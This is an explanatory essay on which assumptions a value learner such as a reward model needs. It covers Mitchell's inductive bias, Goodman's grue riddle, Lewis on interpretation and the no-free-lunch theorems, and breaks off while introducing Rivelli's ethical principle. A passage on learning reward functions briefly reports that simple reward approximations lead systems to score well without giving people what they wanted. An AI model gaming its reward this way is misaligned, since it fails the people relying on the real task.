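# Which assumptions a value learner needs, and how to tell them from harmful prejudice

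## What is a value learner, and what counts as a bias in one?

A value learner is a person or machine that works out what other people want, or what is right, from a finite record of choices, ratings, statements or reactions. Children do this, and so do the systems that AI companies train on human judgements to make chatbots behave as people would like. No such record covers every situation, so a value learner has to go beyond it. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several separate arguments that no learner can do this without assumptions that the record does not supply. Computer scientists call such an assumption a "bias", which is also the everyday word for unfairness, and the two meanings are often confused.

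*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) records in unusual detail the evidence a young child has for learning the rules of a house. Observers filmed 26 families in the western United States when the infant was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. They logged every occasion on which the mother tried to stop the infant or criticised what it had done. They recorded 1,861 such situations in 72 visits, about ten an hour. Only 6% concerned hurting someone, 38% concerned danger to the child, and the rest concerned mess or inconvenience. Mothers gave a reason in 41% of situations. The reasons were not always obvious even to adults. After reviewing the recordings, the observers typically had to phone the mother about 30 to 40% of the situations to ask what had worried her, for example when she had kept the child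 out of a cabinet and the observer did not know what was in it. The child cannot find out this way, but it gets some help from the mother's manner, since 90% of mothers' commands about hurting others were direct orders, compared with 73% of their commands about mess.

The machine example is a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons so that it can score an AI system's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the data behind an influential early one, for OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Each item that reaches the reward model consists of a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, which is still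 a common format according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts the lack of a reason for the preference as a basic weakness of the method, because the label doesn't record which features of the answers decided it. The contractors also didn't write most of the prompts, so they had to guess what somebody else had wanted.

A child and a reward model both receive judgments about particular cases, mostly without the reasons, and have to evaluate cases that nobody has judged.

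### Reward functions and policies

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much someone wants it. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) treats the reward function as what to achieve and the policy as how to achieve it. For a robot that scrambles eggs, the reward function scores the state of the egg, while the policy determines every movement of the arm.

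Nobody knows how to write down a good reward function for a robot that scrambles eggs. The function would have to take the robot's sensor readings as input. As Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted. So researchers try to learn the function instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it.

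Learning from demonstrations requires somebody who can demonstrate the behaviour. To avoid this requirement, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes both methods as seeking the same hidden reward function from different data. However, a reward model learns only relative scores from comparisons. In the usual set-up, a one-point gap between two answers means that people will prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and adding a hundred points to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

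### Why a learner without bias cannot generalise

The classic argument comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and a small example shows it. Suppose a house has a rule about cups that could depend only on whether the cup is glass or plastic and whether it is full or empty. The child has reached for a cup twice. Its mother stopped it when the cup was glass and full, and let it carry on when the cup was plastic and empty.

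| Cup | What the child saw | "No glass" | "Nothing full" | "No full glasses" | "No glass, nothing full" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full glass | Stopped | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Empty plastic | Allowed | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Empty glass | Not seen | Stop | Allow | Allow | Stop |
| Full plastic | Not seen | Allow | Stop | Allow | Stop |

These four rules are the only ones that fit what the child saw, because there are only four ways to fill in the two unseen rows. For each unseen cup, two rules forbid it and two permit it. A learner that admits every possible rule and prefers none therefore faces an exact tie over each cup.

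Watching for longer does not break the tie. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of cup. If a child had seen 1,000 of them, over 16 million rules would still fit everything so far. For each of the 24 unseen kinds, exactly half of those rules would give one answer and half the other, so an unbiased learner could repeat what it had seen but could not predict anything new.

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples (as quoted by Gordon and desJardins). Machine-learning researchers now call this an inductive bias, and the term is not a criticism. Mitchell's examples include knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the training examples came from, and a preference for simplicity.

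People have inductive biases about rules too. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, cite an earlier finding that people can infer a rule from a single example of someone deliberately causing a bad outcome. They infer a rule against causing that outcome but not against allowing it, though a broader rule against both would fit the example just as well.

How much does the argument establish? Less than people sometimes take from it, as Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out. It shows that a learner needs some bias, and is silent on which. Suppose the rule of the house is "no glass". A child with a leaning towards "nothing full" will then get both unseen cups wrong, and is arguably worse off than a child who declines to guess. (The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s make a related point about averages over all possible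 problems.)

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability gives a way to write an inductive bias down. A prior is a set of probabilities that the learner holds before the data arrive, and Bayes' rule gives the change that the data should make to them. For two rival hypotheses A and B, and data D, the handiest version uses odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

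The odds of A against B after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under A divided by its probability under B.

Let A be the rule "no glass" and B the rule "nothing full", and suppose the child starts out thinking A three times as likely as B. The two cups the child has seen are equally probable under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. As in Mitchell's tie, when two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the prior decides between them.

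Now the child picks up an empty glass and its mother does nothing. Suppose that if the rule is "no glass", she would do nothing one time in ten, because she was looking elsewhere, and that if the rule is "nothing full", she would do nothing nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so the odds for "no glass" fall from 3 to 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, and its probability falls from 75% to 25%. A second child who started at 27 to 1 for "no glass" and saw the same thing would still favour it by 3 to 1.

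The calculation assumed a prior and a pair of figures for how reliably the mother enforces her rules. The second kind of assumption is easier to overlook. Christiano and colleagues needed one too. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

A bias can also be too rigid for evidence to shift. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* distinguishes a preferential bias, which enough evidence can overcome, from an exclusive bias, which keeps the learner from considering certain hypotheses at all. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, an exclusive bias gives those hypotheses prior odds of zero, which no evidence can raise.

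### Four senses of "bias"

So far "bias" has meant a learner's preference among generalisations. Most people who write about bias in AI mean something else. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) found several meanings in use and no common framework. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) distinguishes inductive bias, human cognitive bias and unfairness. Statisticians use the word in a fourth sense, and confusing these meanings leads to practical mistakes.

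One kind of bias in a value learner is inductive bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) discuss two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's language model Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Because the preference data were the same, replacing the raters would not address the cause of the difference. Christian and colleagues traced differences of this kind to the language models from which developers build reward models. Their comparisons evidently did not settle whether a leaning towards love or towards freedom is a fault.

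In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the gap between its average estimate, over many samples, and the true value. An unbiased estimator can be less accurate than a biased one. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 60% of the time, and a learner estimates that figure from a single choice. If it reports the observed share, its estimate is either 100% or 0%. Over many samples these estimates average 60%, so the estimator is unbiased, but each one is off by at least 40 points. A learner that moves the observed share halfway towards 50% reports 75% or 25%. Its average is 55%, so it is biased, but it is never off by more than 35 points, and its average squared error is about a quarter as large. A strong inductive bias also doesn't imply a large statistical bias. Turney shows, in a simple model, that the strongest possible inductive bias minimizes statistical bias when the inductive bias is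 correct and maximizes it when it is wrong.

Psychologists use "bias" to mean systematic error in human judgement. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a person comparing two answers may reward the confident one even when it is wrong. Suppose a whole team of raters does this, and a reward model learns to predict their choices perfectly. The model is unbiased as a predictor of what the raters choose, but biased as a measure of what they want, which is presumably true answers. Testing it on new comparisons from the same team won't reveal this bias, because those comparisons contain the same error.

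"Bias" can also mean unfair treatment of a group. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) traces this use in computing to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 applied it to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Reducing this kind of bias can require more inductive bias, as an example from Hellström, Dignum and Bensch's *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) shows. Suppose a bank wants a loan program that makes mistakes equally often for women and for men. It can bar the learner from every rule whose error rates differ between the two groups. The learner then has fewer rules to choose from, which is a stronger inductive bias, added to reduce unfairness. They also caution that if the "correct" answers in the data are the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers, equal error rates show only that the program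 is no more unfair than the officers were.

Clean data don't guarantee fairness either. In *Defining bias in AI-systems*, Lindloff and Siegert (2025) imagine a school curriculum designed with data from every child in the world. The curriculum would still seem unfair if it expected disabled and able-bodied children to learn the same things at the same speed.

"Prejudice" is the better word for a bias that is faulty or harmful, although the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer used the German word for it, *Vorurteil*, neutrally, for any judgement made before all the evidence is in. Mitchell's argument shows that every value learner that goes beyond its record has inductive biases, but not which ones to keep. That leaves two questions: which biases does a value learner need in order to learn what people want, or what is right, at all, and which of the biases it has are prejudices?

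## Why do past choices fit endlessly many accounts of what someone values?

A learner cannot break Mitchell's tie just by expecting more of the same. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that "the same" has no definite meaning until the learner has chosen concepts for describing the evidence. He called this difficulty the new riddle of induction, where induction means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

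### Grue and bleen

David Hume posed the old riddle in the eighteenth century. Bread has always nourished people, but that does not guarantee that the next loaf will. Goodman thought that nobody could supply such a guarantee and that nobody needed one. He wanted to know which predictions people accept as reasonable, and by what rule. An obvious first rule, as Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, is that instances of a generalisation support it, so a thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green".

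Goodman's counterexample uses an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. No stone has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. If a generalisation is supported by its instances, these emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones people first examine in 2030 will be blue.

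Assuming that nature is uniform doesn't help. If the emeralds of 2030 are green, the pattern in green continues and the pattern in grue breaks, and if they are blue, the reverse happens. Hume asked why the future should resemble the past. Even if it does, we still have to say in which respects, which is Goodman's question.

A predicate is projectible if its observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones. Goodman said in a 1947 letter that he could usually tell whether a predicate was projectible but could not adequately define projectibility (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, 2014).

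### Forty lunches

Suppose a value learner has watched a man eat 40 lunches in an office canteen, and he picked the vegetarian dish every time. Here are four accounts of what he values, each with the dish he would choose on other occasions if it were true.

| What he values | Canteen, next week | Canteen, 2030 | Restaurant with colleagues, next week | Alone at home, tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
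| Vegetarian food | Vegetarian | Vegetarian | Vegetarian | Vegetarian |
| Vegetarian food before 2030, meat from then on | Vegetarian | Meat | Vegetarian | Vegetarian |
| Vegetarian food in the canteen, meat elsewhere | Vegetarian | Vegetarian | Meat | Meat |
| Vegetarian food when watched, meat when alone | Vegetarian | Vegetarian | Vegetarian | Meat |

All four accounts fit the 40 lunches perfectly, and 400 more lunches of the same kind would not change their relative odds. There is also a bent account for every future date, every place where the man has not yet eaten, and every combination of these.

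Even a complete record of someone's choices would fit many accounts of what they value, as the philosopher David Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He describes an interpretation of a person as giving each possible world two numbers, one for how probable the person thinks it is and one for how desirable they find it. An interpretation fits if everything the person would do, after any evidence, is the best option by those numbers. Suppose two worlds are alike in everything a man sees and does, but the animals on a distant farm thrive in one and suffer in the other. A sensible interpretation might give the thriving world 80% of the two worlds' combined probability and a desirability of 10, and the suffering world 20% and −10. The average desirability is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If we swap both pairs of numbers, the average is still 6, so the new interpretation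 fits the man's choices equally well. But it says that he thinks the animals are probably suffering and is glad of it.

### Idle bends and live ones

Most people would find the version about being watched more plausible than the version that bends in 2030. The two have the same form, so the difference must come from what we know about people, such as that they care what their colleagues think of them. A man who prefers meat, works among people who admire vegetarians and values looking good to observers would produce the last row of the table. Looking good to observers is an ordinary thing to value, and it bends only when someone describes its effects in terms of food. I know of no ordinary value that would make a man switch to meat on 1 January 2030.

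An account in which a man's food choices change on a particular date can become plausible if the learner finds out that he has pledged to give up meat until then. For example, a man who gives up meat for Lent changes what he eats at Easter.

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, give two conditions under which projecting from a sample is reliable: the sampler draws at random, and the intrinsic properties of things don't depend on which of them are sampled. Grue fails even when both hold. If all emeralds are green, whichever ones people examine before 2030 will be grue and the rest will not, so projecting grue from the sample gives the wrong answer for the rest. Green can be projected reliably because examining an emerald doesn't change its colour. The canteen meets neither condition, since the learner saw only canteen lunches and a man may choose differently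 because somebody is watching.

Plausible alternatives are worth testing, and often somebody can test them now. Suppose the learner starts at 20 to 1 for "he values vegetarian food" over "he values looking good to observers". After 40 lunches the odds are still 20 to 1. Then a neighbour sees him through a window, alone, eating a burger. If a committed vegetarian would lapse like this one time in a hundred, and a man who only wants to look good would eat meat alone half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/50 and the odds fall to 0.4 to 1. The burger doesn't change the odds between plain vegetarianism and the 2030 version, because both give the same predictions until 2030.

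### Why a ban on dates fails

The usual first objection to grue is that its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", because a green thing is one that is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

The same method works for lunch. A canteen dish is "veat" if it is vegetarian and served before 2030, or contains meat and is served later. It is "megetarian" in the opposite cases. The man's 40 vegetarian lunches were also veat, and "he values veat" is as short as "he values vegetarian food". In this vocabulary, "vegetarian" means veat before 2030 and megetarian afterwards, so wanting vegetarian food sounds very odd.

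Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, regards the symmetry between grue and green as the only new part of the riddle, since philosophers had long known that a pattern can continue in many ways. The symmetry also answers the objection that green emeralds stay the same while grue ones differ, because a grue speaker can have a matching sense of "same".

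A ban on times and places would also forbid too much. Thorn and Schurz point out that "born in France" mentions a place, yet a random sample can give a good estimate of how many members of a group were born there. A value learner under such a ban could never learn that someone keeps Lent.

The learner also cannot just choose the simplest account, because simplicity separates accounts only after someone has fixed the vocabulary. Mitchell listed a preference for simplicity among the useful biases, but Lewis shows that anyone can make any theory simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory then becomes "everything is F".

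### Entrenched words

Goodman's own solution was to prefer the more entrenched predicate. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate that covers the same things, in past predictions. People have often used "green" in predictions and hardly ever "grue", so he favored "green". He thought entrenched categories were right because they were entrenched, not for some further reason.

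This is practical advice for a value learner, which can adopt the evaluative words of the people around it, such as "kind", "greedy" and "fair". But entrenchment measures how often people have used a concept, which is poor evidence of whether they used it justly. People have often projected "unladylike" and "uppity" too. If the man's office has long called vegetarians unmanly, a learner that relies on entrenchment can use that concept to predict from his lunches how he will behave in a fight. It would also be slow to adopt new concepts that help people recognize wrongs they had overlooked. The phrase "sexual harassment" came into wide use only in the 1970s, and until then "flirting" was much better entrenched.

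Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, raises a different objection: it is no easier to find out which predicates people have entrenched than which classes are natural. In the canteen example, everyone who has ever said "vegetarian" said it before 2030, so their usage fits both the hypothesis that they meant vegetarian and the hypothesis that they meant veat. The learner must already favour one of the two concepts to interpret the record of past usage.

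### Does value have natural joints?

Perhaps the ranking comes from nature instead. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that a standard of similarity is in some sense innate. His essay *Natural Kinds* gives the example of an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle, which will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without some prior sense of similarity, no creature could form a habit, because everything would be equally like everything else. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that natural selection produced this sense, and that people revise it as they mature and as science advances.

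Quine's account explains how a child can begin learning at all, and why two children begin in roughly the same place. It gives less reason to think that the starting place is a good one. Selection favours whatever helps a creature survive and reproduce, and a readiness to sort people into "us" and "them" may well have helped. Science has corrected many ideas about which substances are alike, because bad groupings led to failed predictions, but it is much less clear what failed prediction would correct a bad grouping of duties.

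Lewis wanted a standard that does not depend on anybody's habits or ancestry. He argued that some properties are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another, and that physicists try to discover these properties. Naturalness comes in degrees, and an interpreter should, other things being equal, credit people with thoughts about the more natural properties. So an interpreter should take someone to want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, if they were, a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis allowed for the stranger thoughts too, but he held that a person has to set out deliberately to follow a grue-like rule.

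This handles Monday births well but helps less with the lunch choices. The category "vegetarian" is far from physics, since it includes cheese and lentils but excludes gelatine. A ranking by closeness to physics might well put "weighs under 400 grams" above it. If the canteen's vegetarian dishes happened to be the lighter ones, the learner would then conclude that the man wants small meals. Lewis's interpreter uses naturalness, but it also presumes that people have reasonable attitudes for the lives they have led, which is a substantial judgement about what is worth wanting.

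Some philosophers doubt that there is an objective ranking to find. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, agrees with Goodman that there are only relevant kinds, which are habitual, traditional or devised for some new purpose. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, accepts natural kinds but equates their naturalness with how projectible they are. Valero's account may be a good theory of kinds, but it can't help a learner decide which concepts to project, because "project the natural concepts" would then mean "project the projectible ones".

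The answer probably differs between a value learner's two jobs. When the job is to work out what a particular man wants, his psychology may supply natural divisions. Disgust at meat and a wish for approval are different states that each affect many of his choices, so a learner that tells them apart will predict him better. Prediction helps much less in working out what is right. Two people may agree about everything that will happen and still group the cases differently, because one counts equal shares as fair and the other counts shares in proportion to work. If Hacking is right, they should choose the grouping that suits their purpose, but choosing a purpose is itself a value judgement.

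### Background facts and measurements

Norton thinks philosophers have made too much of the symmetry between green and grue. If it were perfect, every fact stated in terms of green would have an exact counterpart in terms of grue. Norton compares this to all lengths and times doubling overnight while all masses halved. Leaving gravity aside, no law of physics would reveal the change, and the sensible conclusion is that someone has merely described the same world in new units. Green and grue would likewise describe the same facts, so we would have nothing to choose between by induction. In any ordinary case the symmetry fails because other facts bear on the two descriptions differently. For example, gems of one type generally share their colour but not their grue-like properties.

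The canteen's cook could break the symmetry of "veat" in the same way, because a veat dish requires a butcher in 2030 but not in 2029. It is more useful to know that tastes in food seldom reverse on a set date, while behaviour often changes with the company people are in. In Norton's view, facts like these justify the prediction, rather than any universal rule of induction. I find this answer the most useful one for a learner that already has a lot of information about people.

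Norton's account is less helpful to a learner that is just starting, because somebody had to learn the facts it relies on through earlier inductions, and Norton accepts that asking how we know those facts leads to further inductions. Giving grue-like hypotheses a low prior does not solve this problem either, because it encodes a preference against them without justifying it.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, looks to measurement for the asymmetry between green and grue. A single direct measurement gives a value with one unbroken range of error, such as 20 °C give or take a degree, and never "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone first examines a green emerald close to midnight at the start of 2030, with a slightly unreliable clock. The result is one small region of uncertainty when described as green or blue, but it splits into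 two separate regions when described as grue or bleen, because the stone is grue if midnight has not yet struck and bleen if it has. Measuring grue requires a clock as well as a device for colour, so a theory that uses grue has to include an extra step. Scorzato therefore measures a theory's complexity by its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that keep the same things measurable with the same precision. This rules out shrinking a theory to "everything is F", since nobody can measure F directly with that precision.

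Scorzato concedes that requiring an unbroken range is not enough. The requirement excludes concepts that nobody can measure, though science depends on them, and it allows a crude rule with a long list of exceptions, so the measure of complexity is also needed. The first problem matters more for a value learner, which can record what the man picks but not what he values. If its basic concepts are the ones it can measure, "he values whatever he picks" will look simple, and the account on which he wants his colleagues' approval will look needlessly complicated.

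### A ranking of concepts

Goodman's riddle shows that a value learner must rank some concepts above others as ways to continue a pattern before it sees any data. It can't get this ranking from the record of past choices, because the record fits "vegetarian" and "veat" equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems reach a formally similar result by averaging over every way a record might continue.

The learner needs a ranking only before it sees the data in question, so the ranking can come from earlier experience, although learning from that experience also required some ranking. The ranking can also differ by subject. A learner may reasonably expect tastes in food to be steady and tastes in music to change. Thorn and Schurz let a learner project even very artificial properties when conditions are good, and find that natural properties are more reliable mainly when the sample is small. This applies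 to a learner that has only seen one man's choices at forty lunches in the same room, which are a small sample of what he wants.

The ranking also need not be absolute, and for a value learner it should be what Turney calls a preferential bias. If "no meat until Easter" starts with a low probability, a few spring lunches will be enough to show that the man keeps Lent, but if it starts at zero, the learner will interpret every Easter roast as a lapse.

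## What do the no-free-lunch theorems show about learning values?

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that if we average over every possible pattern in the data, no way of learning from examples predicts new cases better than any other. Wolpert called such results "no-free-lunch theorems". The relevant ones here are about supervised learning, in which a learner receives examples with the right answers attached and then has to predict the answers for new cases. Reward models learn this way.

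### Eight kinds of phone call

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, prove a small case by counting. Their example is about which bowls of oatmeal taste good, but the same count works for a phone that learns when its owner wants it to ring. Suppose the phone describes each call by three yes-or-no features: whether the caller is a relative, whether the owner is at work, and whether the caller has just tried once before. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of call. The phone has learned what the owner wants for six kinds and has to guess for the other two. This table gives the number of correct guesses in each case.

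| What the owner wants for the two unseen kinds | Phone guesses ring, ring | Ring, silent | Silent, ring | Silent, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, ring | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring, silent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent, ring | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Silent, silent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every column adds up to four correct guesses out of eight, so the phone averages 50% whatever it guesses. This is true whether it followed a pattern in the six known kinds, did the opposite of what the pattern suggests, or picked at random.

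The six known answers don't matter either. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight kinds of call, and they fall into 64 groups of four, where the members of a group agree about the six known kinds. Every method averages 50% within each group, so it averages 50% over all 256. The same argument works for any number of cases, as long as the learner has not seen them all:

$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{f} \text{error}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

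Here *m* is the number of kinds of case, *f* ranges over all the ways of labelling them, and error(*A*, *f*) is the share of unseen cases that method *A* gets wrong when *f* is the true labelling. Wolpert and Schaffer's full theorem also covers cases where the right answer is partly random.

The theorem counts only cases the learner has not yet seen, so a learner gets no credit for remembering earlier ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this to studying a search that only visits new places. The theorem also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, and it can fail for other measures of error. For example, if the penalty is the square of the error, a learner that always gives a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 0.25, while one that always gives 0% or 100% averages 0.5.

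### Goodman's riddle or Hume's problem?

Computer scientists often describe the theorem as a formal version of Hume's problem of induction. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that it is a formal version of Goodman's riddle instead. The argument rests on how the proof works. For any concept *C*, define a partner *C′* that agrees with *C* on the cases the learner has seen and disagrees everywhere else:

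$$C'(x) = \begin{cases} C(x) & \text{if the learner has seen } x \\ \text{not } C(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The record is the same whether the true concept is *C* or *C′*, so the learner makes the same guesses either way. If it gets 70% of the unseen cases right when *C* is true, it gets 30% right when *C′* is true. Every concept has exactly one partner, so the average over all concepts is 50%. *C′* is related to *C* as grue is to green.

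Goodman gave one example of a bent concept, whereas the theorem covers every learner and every concept. Lauc removes this difference by restating the riddle as the claim that any inductive strategy has an average predictive accuracy of 50% across all possible languages. This holds if the set of languages is unrestricted, or if shuffling the cases always produces a language that is already in the set. Very few sets have that property, so the result usually does not apply to a learner that can exclude some languages in advance.

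Lauc seems right about the construction, but the theorem is also relevant to Hume. Hume first argued that pure logic cannot show that induction will succeed, because induction could fail without contradiction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald interpret the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of this step, since the theorems describe, for any learner, a possible situation in which it does badly. Hume then argued that past success cannot justify induction either, because the argument would be circular. The theorems don't address that second step, so they don't by themselves rule out having a reason to trust one learner over another.

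### An owner who tosses coins

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, though not that they are equivalent in practice. His conclusion depends on giving every labelling the same weight, which is a strong assumption, though it looks neutral. Giving each of the 256 labellings a probability of 1/256 is the same as tossing a fair coin for each of the eight kinds of call, because (1/2)⁸ = 1/256. If coin tosses determined the owner's wishes, the phone could not use her wishes about one kind of call to predict her wishes about the next, so all learners would do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early critique by Rao and colleagues, who called this a universe "in which learning is impossible".

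Wolpert answered that the burden of proof lies with anyone who prefers a different weighting of learning problems. Other weightings could favour any algorithm over any other, but he showed that averaging over the weightings again leaves the algorithms tied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average needs justifying as much as the first. They see no reason to accept that an objective probability distribution governs which learning problems arise, let alone a uniform one.

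A weaker result holds without any averaging. Every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. If a phone's initial assumption is that people welcome calls from relatives, it will serve most owners well but do badly for someone who is avoiding her family. A phone with the opposite initial assumption would do well for her.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results of this kind for learners that predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. In the simplest version, a learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any given method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning they could all go on one numbered list, and fails on uncountably many. For some learning problems, each method also has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first fails. These results compare possible sequences, however,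 and a person's wishes may well come from a small, orderly part of what is possible.

### Simplicity in real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are orderly in a way that one learner can exploit across many subjects. They measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Most possible data sets have no short description. If every string of bits of a given length is equally likely, the chance that some program at least ten bits shorter than the string produces it is at most 1 in 512. The labels in the real data sets they tested were much easier to compress than such random strings.

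Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even in subjects they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. It predicted new cases well, although the images had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained versions of GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones, and this bias was stronger in trained versions.

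This is good evidence against using the theorems to predict that general-purpose learners will fail. It also gives some support to the idea that human choices are learnable, since clicking on an advert is a choice. But people may not want what they click on, and a separate impossibility result concerns inferring preferences from choices.

Goodman's problem with simplicity also remains for small records. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a million labelled photographs. But for six kinds of phone call, it can easily exceed the length of the whole record, so the choice of language can decide which rule counts as simplest.

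### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can justify using a standard method even if no learner suits every situation. In their account, most standard methods need a model as well as data. The model might be a set of rules to choose from or a prior over hypotheses. It contains the inductive bias, so we can ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it receives.

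Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the rule in a given set that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If the set contains *N* rules and there are *n* examples, the expected error rate of the rule it picks exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

This is true whatever the real pattern is, provided that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases.

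Suppose the phone now has a record of 200 calls, each described by ten features. There are 22 rules that depend on at most one feature: two for each feature, plus "always ring" and "never ring". With these rules, the limit is about 0.09, so the phone's expected error rate is within nine percentage points of the best rule's. With every possible rule for the 1,024 kinds of call, the limit is 1.33, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

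Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) bases a defence of simplicity on this kind of result. A learner gets a better guarantee only if it starts with a simpler set of rules. But the guarantee only compares the chosen rule with others in the same set. If the owner, while at work, wants calls from relatives only when they ring twice, the best rule that uses one feature may be a poor one, and the phone will reliably learn a rule that does about as well as that. Prior knowledge about the owner therefore has to limit how far the learner simplifies.

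The guarantee distinguishes good methods from bad ones. The same mathematics shows that a perverse method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes on the examples, will come close to the worst rule in the set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it absurd to call the two methods equally justified. The difference between the methods is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because when the owner tosses coins, every rule is wrong about half the time on new calls, so the best rule in the set is no better than the worst.

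The guarantee cannot justify the set of rules itself. The reason for choosing that set usually comes from earlier learning, so the regress that Norton faces returns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's problem. They take some comfort from the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that although every induction needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one. The maker of the phone has to show only that people's wishes about calls tend to depend on who is ringing and when, not that the universe is orderly.

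Two conditions of this argument are often hard to meet in value learning. First, the examples must come from the same source as the new cases, but a learner may have only seen a man eat in his office canteen. Second, the learner must have a separate list of the rules it will consider, and a deep neural network does not come with one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the line between method and model is much more contentious for such networks, which makes it harder to say which assumption needs defending.

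### Rivelli's Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle

The philosopher Luca Rivelli applies these ideas to ethics in a paper for IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). According to his "Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle", a machine cannot get a coherent ethics from data alone, because people have to choose some of its biases before or after it learns. He gives three reasons and holds that any one would be enough.

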